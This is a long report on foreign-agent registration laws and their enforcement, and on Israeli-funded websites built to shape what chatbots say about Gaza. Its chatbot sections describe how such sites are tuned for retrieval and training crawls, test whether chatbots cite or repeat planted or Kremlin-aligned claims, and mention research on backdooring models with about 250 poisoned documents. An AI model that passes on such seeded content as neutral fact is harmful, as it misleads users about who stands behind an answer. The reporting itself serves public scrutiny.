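Prosecutors can also charge foreign agents under Section 951, which applies only to people who agree to operate in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. Working for a private foreign client or acting on a mere request isn't enough, but the conduct need not be political. In 2023 a jury convicted Michael McMahon, a former New York police sergeant, of acting as a Chinese agent by investigating a man whom his co-conspirators wanted to force back to China. President Trump pardoned McMahon in November 2025.

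Under 18 U.S.C. § 951, the maximum sentence for acting as a foreign government's agent without notifying the Attorney General is ten years, twice the maximum for failing to register under FARA. Diplomats and people engaged in lawful commercial transactions are exempt. Registering under FARA satisfies the notice requirement, but notifying the Attorney General does not satisfy FARA.

To convict the Ohio designer under Section 951, prosecutors would have to connect the work to the Russian government. Under FARA, the designer's dealings with the Moscow firm would be enough on their own.

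FARA filings are public, but a notice under Section 951 goes to the Attorney General, so the public learns about the relationship only if prosecutors bring charges. The resulting court papers can reveal far more than a FARA filing because investigators rather than the agent write them, but they tend to appear years after the event.

### Enforcement before and after 2016

For half a century, ignoring FARA carried little legal risk. Kim, Hurst and Siegel (2021), in *High-Profile Enforcement as an Effective Deterrence Mechanism*, cite seven known criminal cases between 1966 and 2015 and no civil action since 1991. One Washington lobbyist told them that the Justice Department did not make even basic inquiries before the 2016 election.

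Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) increased after 2016. The Justice Department's inspector general criticised lax enforcement that year, and the inquiry into Russian interference in the election gave prosecutors several large cases. Covington counts several dozen criminal FARA charges since then, and more prosecutions in the last several years than in the preceding half century. The results were uneven. King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty First Century* mentions an acquittal in 2019, and President Trump pardoned some of the best-known defendants at the end of his first term.

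In a memo dated 5 February 2025, Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, narrowed criminal charges under FARA and Section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She told the FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance.

The same memo closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) describes the task force as the source of a number of the Department's criminal investigations. Before it existed, the FBI's counterintelligence staff had focused on the theft of secrets and paid less attention to attempts to sway the public. For content operations, the closure may matter more than the limit on charges, because a prosecutor who is free to charge the operator of a covert news site may never hear of the site if nobody at the FBI has the job of looking for it.

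The memo affected existing cases within months. In August 2025 a judge granted the Department's request, based on the memo, to drop the foreign-agent charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar, whom prosecutors had accused of taking bribes from Azerbaijan. Trump pardoned Cuellar and his wife on the remaining charges in December. Saul Ewing found no significant new FARA prosecution in 2025.

Enforcement did not stop altogether. A jury has since convicted David Rivera, a former congressman from Florida, of FARA violations in a case that predates the memo. More recently, FARA.us reported that the Department had deferred the prosecution of Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst charged in 2024 with working for South Korea. The Department's signals conflict as well. In a September 2025 memorandum, the president told investigators to use FARA against groups linked to domestic terrorism. The August 2026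 announcement came less than a week after Todd Blanche became Attorney General, which Covington thinks may indicate a shift. In September, the Department restated the penalties in a press release, which the law firm Wiley covers in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*.

The memo's preferred alternative, civil enforcement, is weak. King & Spalding notes that the Act has no civil penalty. The Department can request voluntary compliance by letter, decide that someone must register, and then ask a court to order registration.

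In *Attorney General v. Wynn* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the duty to register ends when the agent stops acting for the principal. After that, the Department can no longer make the agent file, though a criminal charge remains possible for five years after the agent's last act. This helps operators who build a site for one story and then abandon it, as the Storm-1516 team has often done since 2025, because the campaign may be over before anyone sends a letter. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere in the country, and senators from both parties have introduced a bill to reverse it.

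### What the Manafort case changed

The best evidence that enforcement changes behaviour comes from one prosecution. Paul Manafort, who ran Donald Trump's campaign for part of 2016, had done millions of dollars' worth of work for a pro-Russian party in Ukraine without registering. In June 2017 the press heavily covered his failure to comply with FARA, and in October a grand jury indicted him. Kim and colleagues asked whether other lobbyists then started to declare clients they had been hiding.

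No list of undeclared clients exists, so the 2021 working paper looked for indirect signs in around 291,000 filings from 2010 to 2018. About 281,000 of these came from lobbyists registered under the LDA, which had no comparable scandal in those years. The paper recorded whether each filing named a client who had never appeared before, and whether the lobbying firm was also new. A sudden rise in first-time clients would suggest that firms had begun to declare existing work.

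They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in LDA filings after June 2017 from the change in FARA filings over the same period, so that a general boom in lobbying cancels out. For example, if the share of first-time clients rose by six percentage points under FARA and by one point under the LDA, the estimated effect would be five points. The actual data showed a sharp rise specific to FARA, and the new clients came disproportionately from countries with severe corruption or human rights abuses, the clients a lobbyist would most want to conceal.

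The published version, *Status-Amplified Deterrence*, appeared in the journal Organization Science in 2025 and covers filings from 2014 to 2022. Its main result, according to Maryland Smith Research's *As DOJ Deprioritizes Foreign Lobbying Laws, Study Finds Enforcement Against Paul Manafort* (2025), is that in the four years after Manafort's indictment, the annual value of declared lobbying for foreign governments rose by 56%. The researchers argue that prosecuting a prominent person has an outsized effect because the press covers it and law firms then use the story to sell compliance advice.

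The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others also cut ties with Qatar in June 2017, and both sides spent heavily on influence in Washington. Some of the increase may therefore reflect new work rather than more honest reporting of existing work. A comparison with domestic lobbying can't fully correct for this, because the dispute affected only foreign clients.

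Still, the lobbyists' own accounts fit the researchers' explanation. They told Kim and colleagues that the fee was trivial and the forms straightforward, but that they disliked being publicly associated with an unsavoury client. After the Manafort case, the risk of prosecution outweighed that embarrassment.

Covert operators abroad have less reason to register than lobbyists do. A lobbyist can register and still do the job, since a senator's office will usually take the meeting anyway, but a fake local newspaper would defeat its own purpose by declaring its Russian sponsor. The Manafort effect could plausibly extend to Americans hired by these operations, such as video makers, advertising agencies and bloggers with large followings. Some contractors on AI campaigns do register, as Clock Tower X and Piro did for Israel.

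If fear of prosecution drove the increase, the 2025 memo should reverse some of it, and Hurst expects lobbyists to scale back their reporting. So far, however, Saul Ewing has found that registrations by organisations held steady or rose in 2025 compared with 2024. This is only weak evidence against Hurst, because demand for lobbyists may also have grown and nobody can count the people who stopped registering.

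### What the filings leave out

A filing can also be on time and still hide the source of the money. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *The Leniency Lobby* (2026) examined all 3,002 forms that opened a new relationship between an agent and a foreign principal from January 2013 to May 2026. Excluding governments, parties and companies left 197 individuals. The paper classed 70 of them as high-risk because they were under sanctions, faced a legal case, or had been accused of corruption or human rights abuses in credible media.

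For 43% of the 70, someone else paid the fees: a company, law firm, political party, relative or other individual. In a quarter of the high-risk cases, the filings did not disclose who paid. The exact amount could be established for only 46 clients, ten of whom had agents who worked for free. In the other cases, the agents either withheld the figure on the grounds that they were also providing legal services or left the form incomplete.

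It is not improper in itself for a third party, such as a relative, to pay a registrant openly, but disclosure is of little use when readers can't tell from the payer's name who is behind the payment. Jho Low, the financier whom American prosecutors accuse of masterminding the theft of billions from the Malaysian state fund 1MDB, had five registrants between 2018 and 2024. Their work included videos and social media posts meant to shift opinion about the case. Two nominees paid more than $3 million. The registration forms described Low as a philanthropist, investor and entrepreneur and omitted the criminal case. Low maintains his innocence.

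Political parties can serve the same purpose. The Democratic Party of Albania hired a Washington firm in 2025 for $250,000 a month. Mother Jones reported that a newly created foundation with a suburban New Jersey address paid for the campaign. The filing named an individual who guaranteed the contract but did not name the foundation.

The audit covers individuals, so its percentages can't be applied to governments. A ministry that openly hires a Washington firm has little reason to pay through a relative. But governments' agents fill in the same forms, and the Department does not routinely establish where the money came from before publishing them. The Collective recommends a standard ledger for each client that names whoever paid, including the people behind any intermediary. For content operations, that would be more useful than a longer description of the work.

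One of the Collective's lower-risk cases comes close to a state-backed content operation. In 2017 a Washington nonprofit called the Saudi American Public Relation Affairs Committee spent millions on a campaign against Qatar, including a website, "The Qatar Insider", that presented itself as independent journalism. After the group itself came forward to ask how to register, the FARA Unit told it that naming the American nonprofit was not enough and that it had to file for the Saudi national who had founded and led it.

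### State broadcasters and a local news site

The Justice Department has had the most success in getting media to register when their state ties were already public. In November 2017 T&R Productions, the American company that produced programmes for the Russian state broadcaster RT, registered under pressure from the Department. The American arm of CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, registered in early 2019. That year a federal court in Florida also held that a company that had agreed to broadcast a Russian state news agency's radio programmes was a "publicity agent" and had to register, rejecting its argument that it was only selling airtime.

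These registrations put contracts and budgets on the public record, but gave viewers little information about ownership that they could not have found with a search engine. RT's case also suggests that covert funding can follow when open channels close. T&R stopped production in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and in 2024 prosecutors charged two RT employees with secretly funding Tenet Media, a company in Tennessee.

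In a September 2020 determination letter, the Justice Department's FARA Unit formally found that AJ+, the American online video outlet of Qatar-funded Al Jazeera, had to register, and gave it thirty days to do so. FARA.us (2025) counted 1,879 days without a registration or a lawsuit, and found no other determination letter that had ended this way. Republican members of Congress pressed the Biden administration to act, without result. A determination letter cannot compel registration by itself, and a lawsuit would require the Department to prove in court that a working newsroom acts for a foreign state.

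In 2026 a former mayor of Arcadia, a small city near Los Angeles, pleaded guilty over a news site that operated under undisclosed Chinese direction. Unlike Dougan, the operator was within reach of an American court and had a public reputation to lose. The plea came after the 2025 memo, so the new policy has not ended every case about covert publishing. But the plea did not help people who had already read the site, because the register had no entry that could have warned them.

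## Israel's registered chatbot campaigns and whether their labels reach readers

Israel's government pays American firms to publish web pages meant to influence what chatbots answer about Gaza. The firms have registered under FARA, filed their contracts with the Justice Department, and named the sponsor on their pages. The case therefore shows how much a disclosure rule can achieve when the operator obeys it.

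### The Clock Tower X contract

Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, registered his firm Clock Tower X, based in Medina, Ohio, as a foreign agent on 18 September 2025. According to Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels turning ChatGPT*, Clock Tower X's work is part of an Israeli Foreign Ministry campaign with a 2025 budget of 545 million shekels ($145 million). LaPam, the government's advertising agency, coordinates the campaign. Havas Media Germany, part of the French advertising group Havas, hires the American firms.

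Clock Tower X's original contract ran to the end of 2025 and was worth $6 million, or $1.5 million a month for four months. According to Shaw (2025), in *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*, the firm had to make at least 100 original videos, graphics, audio clips or texts each month, plus 5,000 variations on them, and tailor 80% of the output to Gen Z platforms such as TikTok. It also had to deliver 50 million paid advertising views a month at under $2 per thousand. Those views would cost less than $100,000 a month, a small part of the fee.

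The clause on chatbots is vaguer. It commits the firm to providing "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", as quoted in Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk* (2026). The phrase has no settled technical meaning. In practice the firm built websites that chatbots might find and use when someone asks about Israel. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of raising pages in search rankings. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war* reports that the firm's performance under the contract is measured partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches. The firm must also place its messages in outlets of Salem Media, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is an executive.

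Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, read a 26 December filing as increasing the contract from $6 million to $9 million. In June Clock Tower X (2026) filed an order from Havas for $4.5 million a month from April to October, a total of $31.5 million. News reports give a total of $46.5 million for the whole contract, which is correct if the $9 million was a new order on top of the first $6 million. On Poulson's reading the total would be $40.5 million. The register files each order separately, so readers have to add them up themselves and can reach totals $6 million apart.

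The June filing also describes the work in less detail than the first contract did. Havas called all seven payments "Digital Advertising", and Parscale described the method of performance as "Monthly fee for services". The June order did not reveal that the campaign had paid for AI-generated text messages, advertising in conservative media and outreach to influencers, which a Wall Street Journal investigation found a month later (Ynet, *$45 million for AI text messages*, 2026).

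### Piro and the Hanover Institute

Piro, a New York media company, works for the same client. In its registration statement, which the Justice Department received on 2 June 2026, Piro (2026) named Havas Media Germany, on behalf of LaPam, as its foreign principal. The Jerusalem Post found two work orders in the filings:

- The "Digital Storytelling Pilot", agreed on 30 April, was worth $900,000, of which $400,000 was for video production. Piro listed websites and short-form video platforms as outlets but had yet to decide which ones.
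- The "Fact-Based Content Initiative", dated 20 July, was worth $100,000. Piro disclosed it nine days later.

Piro registered 33 days after the first agreement, which is past the ten-day limit unless the work started late.

The best-known product is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that answers questions such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" in long reports without bylines. The Guardian counted 124 reports with more than 560,000 words in nine days, or about 62,000 words a day, according to Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*. For *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media ran three of the reports through Pangram, an AI-detection tool, which classed everything except the bibliographies as machine-written. Three reports are a small sample and detectors make mistakes,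 but few research institutes could write that fast without AI.

404 Media also found that the site has an llms.txt file, a plain-text page that makes a website easier for language models to read. Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", advertised as a way to shape what chatbots tell people about a brand. But Piro's filings don't mention influencing language models, according to a Politico investigation summarised in Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*. Clock Tower X stated that aim in its contract, but reporters had to infer it in Piro's case from the design of the site.

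One example of the content is a Hanover report that Piro (2026) filed on 7 August. It examines 36 explainers about the conflict and finds that 19 state at least one contested claim as fact. The questions it lists as contested include whether Israel's conduct is genocide and what Hamas is. Some readers will find that even-handed, and others will see a way of making findings against Israel look like mere opinion. Either way, it helps to know that Israel paid for the report.

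The site states that it is government-funded and that it therefore doesn't call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". So the institute isn't quite a front organisation, although its name suggests an ordinary think tank. The Guardian found that it isn't a legal entity and has no physical address.

### What the register showed and what reporters had to find

The register made the campaign public quickly at the start. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) dates the first contract to 8 September 2025, exactly ten days before Parscale registered. The Examiner dates it to August, which would make the registration late. Shaw reported the terms on 6 October, and Drop Site News dates the start of the publishing to the same month. Americans could read about the plan to influence chatbots around the time it began, whereas the comparable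 step for CopyCop took two and a half years.

Identifying the websites took longer because the contract named none. Clock Tower X sends the Justice Department copies of its articles, but the department's index of those filings has no column for the website on which an article appeared. Readers have to open the documents to find out, and the firm filed ten sets on 2 June 2026 alone. Poulson went through roughly 100 filings and identified nine brands, including Allyvia (the military alliance), Justorium (law) and FactSignal (fact-checking). The Examiner later listed 11 websites. When it asked Parscale about them, he replied, "You didn't 'uncover' anything", saying the filings disclose them all. The individual filings do disclose the websites, but the public had no list until reporters compiled one.

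Clock Tower X first disclosed where the money went in a six-monthly report filed on 18 May 2026, eight months after it registered. Ten days later, Cleveland-Stout and Sweet (2026) used the new disclosures in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* to show that Parscale had passed Israeli money to a group of right-wing businesses.

The filings name Piro's two owners, Daniel Rosenberg and Timothy Piper, and a subcontractor, Hai Tran, who registered as a "Digital Strategist" for a flat fee of $50,000. They don't show whether Tran worked on Hanover, who researches or checks the reports, or who founded the institute. The site's stated reasons for not naming people are that findings should be judged on their sources and that the subject attracts harassment. The second reason is somewhat persuasive, since Piro's registration makes a staff member's home address public.

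A filing can also meet the deadline but reach voters very late. Starboard, which runs a network of conservative news sites, filed papers for a $500,000 Israeli campaign on 28 October 2026, six days before the midterm elections. Shaw (2026) reported the story in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* the day before the vote.

### From the footer to the chatbot's answer

Clock Tower X puts its label at the bottom of the page. In an Allyvia article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February, the notice that the firm distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel" comes after the menu and the copyright line. Visitors who scroll down will see it, but Drop Site News found that most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month because they are written mainly for chatbots.

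Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that, for this work, Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, built a simulated AI platform and tested which pages it would pick up. Pages did best if they had solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, said the aim was to make facts "eligible" to appear in an answer, and that nobody can persuade an AI system directly.

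A label can be lost at several steps before it reaches someone who asks a chatbot a question. Search engines usually show a page's title and a line or two of text, so a label in the footer rarely appears in the results. The chatbot then reads some of the pages, perhaps only in part, and writes a short answer with links. The answer can include the label only if the software passes the end of the page to the model, and the model may still leave it out.

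When Drop Site News reporters asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network's sites. The reporters then asked several chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, another of the sites. They found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli sponsorship, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

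The second question was easier because it named the site, which gave the chatbot a reason to check who runs it. A chatbot that mentions the sponsor in that case might still leave it out when the site is one of several sources for an answer about Gaza.

Other reports got mixed results, including Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, which repeated Politico's questions about Hanover.

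| Test | Sites | What the chatbots did |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cited none of the sites |
| Axios, April 2026 | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT cited none |
| Drop Site News, July 2026 | Clock Tower X | Perplexity and Copilot cited them |
| Politico, in Politis, August 2026 | Hanover | ChatGPT and Perplexity cited it |
| The Jerusalem Post, August 2026 | Hanover | Perplexity relied on it heavily; Claude and Gemini did not cite it |
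| Novara Media, August 2026 | Hanover | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not use it |

These tests were small and informal, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. They show that the sites sometimes get into answers, most often on Perplexity, but not how often this happens or whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) reports a complaint from Jerusalem that Parscale "was supposed to make things better" and that things had only got worse.

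Perplexity's defence is that it gives people links so they can read the originals and decide for themselves, according to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a longer version of the Drop Site article. To see Allyvia's label, a user would have to click the link and scroll to the bottom of the page. Chatbots also don't always link to the original. The Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that the tools invented links and cited copied versions of articles, which may not include the footer. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

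Articles can also reach chatbot answers through training data, a route that is harder to trace. Drop Site News found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI companies use as training data, began storing the Clock Tower X sites in early 2026. If a model learns from an article during training, its answer carries no link. Developers usually strip menus and footers from archived pages before training on them, which would remove the label too.

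Presence in an archive is still weak evidence of influence. Drop Site News cites Anthropic research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model of any size a "backdoor", a hidden reaction to a particular trigger such as an odd phrase. The result doesn't show that 250 articles could shift a model's general account of Gaza.

### Sources without a label

Russian sites aimed at chatbots carry no such notice, so a model has to assess the source without one. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates news sites for disinformation risk, commissioned a test of this. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026) covers two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The test questions came from "data voids", topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian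 village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not.

Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%. An answer counts as repetition even if it names the source and casts doubt on it, so these percentages are higher than the share of answers that endorsed a claim. Claude attributed the Volnoye claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, while Mistral at one point simply answered yes.

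Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about one in five for Claude and one in three for Mistral. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 20%.

The study tested two models and chose topics on which they were likely to fail, so its rates don't apply to ordinary questions about the war. Answers also varied a great deal. The researchers asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and its replies ranged from denying that there was any evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

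GDI also found that counting links can miss part of the problem, because Claude searched the web in two ways and only one produced citations. A label in a page's footer doesn't help readers who aren't told that the model used that page.

On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting in the midterms began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Researchers linked it to the Storm-1516 network. By the next morning Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating the accusation, according to Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that a chatbot gives a claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". She thinks it is unclear whether the network was targeting chatbots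 or just benefited from them.

### Whether people heed a label they can see

Most of the evidence on how people react to sponsor labels is older and comes from social media. In a 2020 experiment by Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross, people watched election misinformation from the Russian broadcaster RT, with or without a notice of its state ties. The notice reduced the video's effect, but only if it was too prominent to miss. In 2023, Patricia Moravec, Avinash Collis and Nicholas Wolczynski found in field data that Facebook's "state-controlled media" labels cut shares of Russian and Chinese state outlets' posts by about a third and likes by almost half. In their experiments, the effect also depended on people noticing the label.

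Twitter, now X, removed its labels from state media accounts in April 2023. NewsGuard found that likes and reposts for English-language Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media were 70% higher in the 90 days after the change than in the 90 days before. Removing the labels can't explain the whole increase, because at around the same time the platform stopped keeping these accounts out of its recommendations, which would have increased their audience anyway.

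These results predate the use of chatbots as a main source of news, and they concern posts in a feed rather than links under an AI answer. But noticing a label probably still matters, so a notice that readers see only if they click through and scroll is likely to be less effective. The wording may matter too. Hanover's footer traces the material from Piro to Havas Media Germany to LaPam, and only the last of these names mentions Israel. Thakker (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes a much clearer notice on IsraelFact.com, a newer site that published at least 119 articles in a month: "Israel pays for this site."

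### Sponsor data that software can read

Readers would not need to find the footer if chatbots could look up the sponsor for them. The simplest change would be to require registrants to list every domain and channel they publish on. The Justice Department could include the list in the open data it already offers, and an AI company could check each source against it before its chatbot answers and show "paid for by Israel" beside the link. Clock Tower X would have about a dozen entries.

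The information could also go on the page. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe themselves to search engines, already has a property for a news organisation's ownership and funding. A site with an llms.txt file, such as Hanover's, could name its sponsor on the file's first line. In 2025 the Justice Department proposed adding a registration number to labels, which would let software match a page to its filing.

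GDI tested a blunter remedy, a list of 191 sites for the model to ignore. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers from Claude without the list, and for one with it. But the list made no clear difference to whether Claude agreed with the claim (10 answers against 13, too few to tell apart). For registered sites, naming the sponsor would be milder than exclusion and would let readers judge the content.

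FARA places no duty on AI companies, so they can leave the label off, just as Keene could with the Canadian films. They could also include it voluntarily. A law requiring them to include it would cover firms with no connection to the foreign government, and they would probably challenge it on free-speech grounds.

A chatbot that relied on the register would warn people about Israel's declared websites but not about Storm-1516's undeclared ones, so people might also take a missing tag as a sign of independence. Tags on a page are easy to fake, for instance to make a rival newspaper look foreign-funded. Register entries would be safer because registrants sign their filings under penalty of perjury.

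Software can filter by any tag it can read, so AI companies worried about propaganda might drop every tagged source, including newspapers that openly declare foreign grants. Outlets that hid their funding would then have an advantage over those that declared it. Platforms have handled such categories badly before. In April 2023 Twitter labelled the American public broadcaster NPR "state-affiliated", the term it used for Russian and Chinese outlets, and NPR stopped posting there.

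## Foreign-influence registers in Britain, Australia, Canada, the EU and US states

Clock Tower X and Piro had to register in the United States because FARA covers almost any foreign client and almost any publicity work. Britain, Australia, Canada and several US states have opened registers since 2018. These registers differ mainly in which sponsors they cover and how close the tie to the sponsor must be. Under some of them, the two firms would not have had to register.

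| Register | Sponsors covered | Latest public count |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, political tier | Foreign governments (except Ireland's), their agencies and ruling parties | 11 entries across both tiers, 5 March 2026 |
| Britain, enhanced tier | Russia and Iran | Most entries are not published |
| Australia | Governments, political organisations, and companies and people tied to them | 127 registrants, 1 February 2024 |
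| Canada | States, foreign organisations and economic entities, and people acting for them | 11 entries, 14 September 2026 |
| Nebraska | Six named adversaries and listed terrorist organisations | 0 registrants, 31 March 2026 |

### Britain

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme opened on 1 July 2025. Its political tier applies when a foreign power directs someone to carry out political influence activities in the UK. The Home Office, the interior ministry, defines a direction in its *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) as an instruction that the person is formally or informally obliged to follow. A request can count if it comes with payment, but payment alone does not, so a newspaper with an unrestricted foreign grant has no duty to register.

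Under the UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS), a company is not a foreign power just because a foreign government owns it. The scheme's political influence tier originally covered any foreign entity, but ministers limited it to foreign powers while the bill was in Parliament, according to the UK government's *Policy statement on draft regulations for FIRS*.

If Clock Tower X aimed its pages at British voters, it would not have to register. Its contract is with Havas, a commercial firm, and under the guidance, arrangements with commercial firms need no registration. But Havas would have to register, because it deals with an Israeli government agency and the scheme covers work done through someone else, wherever the parties are based. Readers of the register would then find an advertising group in Germany, but might still not learn who publishes the pages.

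Under the British scheme, even Havas might have nothing to register if the pages carried a clear notice of the Israeli government's role. FARA requires both a label and a filing, but the British scheme does not count a public communication as political influence if its readers can reasonably tell that a foreign power directed it. If a chatbot then repeated the content without the label, its users would not see who was behind it, and there would be no filing in which to look up the contract or budget.

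The activity must also aim to influence a UK election or referendum, a government decision, a registered party's proceedings, or a member of one of the legislatures. A website hosted abroad qualifies if it clearly targets a British audience. But a network of sites that only tries to improve a government's image, without trying to sway a particular British decision, could stay outside the political tier. News publishers are exempt, and a fake newspaper might try to claim that exemption.

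The enhanced tier closes most of these gaps for Russia and Iran, because it can require registration of any activity they direct. According to the UK government, failure to register carries up to five years in prison under this tier, compared with two under the political tier. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reported in March that ministers were considering adding some Chinese state-owned entities to the enhanced tier.

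Ministers also wanted the enhanced tier because failure to register would be easier to prosecute than espionage or foreign interference. The Home Office's *Impact assessment* (2023) argues that proving a failure to register may rely less on secret evidence. On that reasoning, the tier could be useful even if no Russian agent ever registers.

The same assessment assumed that registrations might fall between Australian and American levels. Britain's public register had 11 entries after eight months, while Australia received 38 registrations in its first seven. The figures are not quite comparable, because Britain publishes enhanced-tier entries only if they concern political influence, and can withhold others for safety reasons.

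The minister Dan Jarvis gave no reason when asked in a parliamentary question why there were no political influence registrations for enhanced-tier countries, and he would not say how many entries were unpublished (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, 2026). According to Parallel Parliament, in April he also gave no number for prosecutions and referred the questioner to the scheme's first annual report, due as soon as practicable after 30 June 2026.

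### Australia

Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme has operated since December 2018, so it has the longest record of the newer registers. The original bill resembled FARA, but Parliament narrowed it. According to Parliament of Australia's *Scheme establishment and operation*, foreign companies and individuals count as foreign principals only if they have a tie to a foreign government or political organisation. For a company, a government stake of more than 15% is enough.

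Acting at a foreign principal's request can trigger the duty to register, as it can under FARA, but taking its money alone does not. The work must aim to influence federal politics, directly or through public opinion, and can include publishing. There are exemptions for lawyers, religious work, the arts and some employees of state-linked businesses, and for registered charities if they disclose the foreign principal. The penalty for not registering ranges from one to five years in prison, depending on what the person knew and whether they went ahead with the activity.

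Australia's register had only nine names when the three-month grace period ended, according to SBS's *Foreign influence list registrations flop*. One was Brendan Nelson, a former minister who had declared his place on the advisory board of the defence company Thales Australia. By February 2024 there were 127 registrants and 361 foreign principals, 112 of them active. China accounted for the most activities in the first three reporting years, followed by Japan and the United States.

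The department in charge has rarely used its powers. By early 2024 it had issued 24 notices demanding information and two provisional transparency notices, which publicly declare that an organisation has ties to a foreign government. Nobody had referred a case for prosecution. The department withdrew the provisional notice against the University of Sydney's Confucius Institute after a month because the institute had changed its governance. The notice against the Australian Council for the Promotion of Peaceful Reunification of China became final in February 2023.

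The Australian parliamentary committee that reviewed the scheme in 2024 concluded that the scheme had failed in its purpose. In its *Committee comment*, it warned that "mere tinkering will not be sufficient" and noted that journalists and parliamentary inquiries had revealed more foreign influence than the register had. Enforcement had focused almost entirely on China, with little success, while Russia and Iran had few or no registrations.

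Much of the committee's criticism concerned the definition of a foreign principal. Where share ownership or board seats did not settle whether an organisation qualified, officials had to show that a government was in a position to exercise "total or substantial control" over it. The committee wanted the test to be whether the government could direct any part of the organisation's activities. It also recommended tracing control through any number of subsidiaries, counting shared board members, and allowing the government-related label to apply to Australian citizens.

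It decided against covering all foreign clients, as FARA does, because many trivial entries would make the register less useful. It also acknowledged that better definitions would not catch people who deliberately conceal their links.

Rory Medcalf, an Australian security scholar, judged the scheme more favourably in evidence to Canadian parliamentarians, published by openparliament.ca. He called it moderately successful, particularly alongside the laws against foreign interference, but said it often recorded relationships of no strategic significance. An article republished by Senator Paterson (2025), an Australian opposition politician, reports that the government accepted the committee's recommendations in June 2024 but had introduced no bill by January 2025. The article also reports that the number of registered Chinese companies fell from 55 to 37 in a year.

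### Canada

Canada passed its Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act in June 2024, and the register opened on 4 August 2026. The first commissioner is Anton Boegman, who used to run elections in British Columbia (Zaia, *Canadian foreign agent registry set to launch Aug 4*).

Canada's registration requirement is broader than Britain's. The Government of Canada's *Registration and compliance* lists three conditions: an arrangement with a foreign principal, the aim of influencing a political or governmental process in Canada, and an activity such as lobbying, spreading information or providing money. Foreign principals include foreign organisations and economic entities as well as states. The political process can be municipal, and a social media post can count as spreading information. Shared opinions or a single meeting are not expected to count as an arrangement, according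 to *Registry of Foreign Influence Activities Now in Effect*, by the law firm McLennan Ross.

Registrants have 14 days to file. The commissioner can fine those who miss the deadline and must publish each violator's name and penalty. The US Justice Department cannot issue such fines under FARA. Fines range from $250 to $1 million. The minister had called an earlier minimum of $50 too low, according to Unpublished's *Public safety minister says $50 minimum fine for foreign agent registry too* (2026), a repost of a National Post story.

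That story also gives the government's estimate that 1,550 businesses and 872 individuals would have to register. The Government of Canada's *Registry of foreign influence activities* listed 11 entries on 14 September, less than half of one per cent of that total. People with existing arrangements had until 3 October to register, and officials check each entry before publishing it, so it was too early to call this a failure.

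Eight registrants made the 11 entries. They include two honorary consuls, a Sinn Féin support group and a liquefied natural gas company with three foreign partners. Charles Burton, one of the first people on the list, registered his work with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese information operations.

The Canada Files Media made the entries closest to a content operation. It declared two arrangements to spread information, one with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and one with CGTN's French-language channel. Both had already ended. The published summaries give the sponsor, the type of activity and the subject, "Legislation", but no fee, article or web address, so a reader could not use them to check whether a suspicious website belonged to either arrangement.

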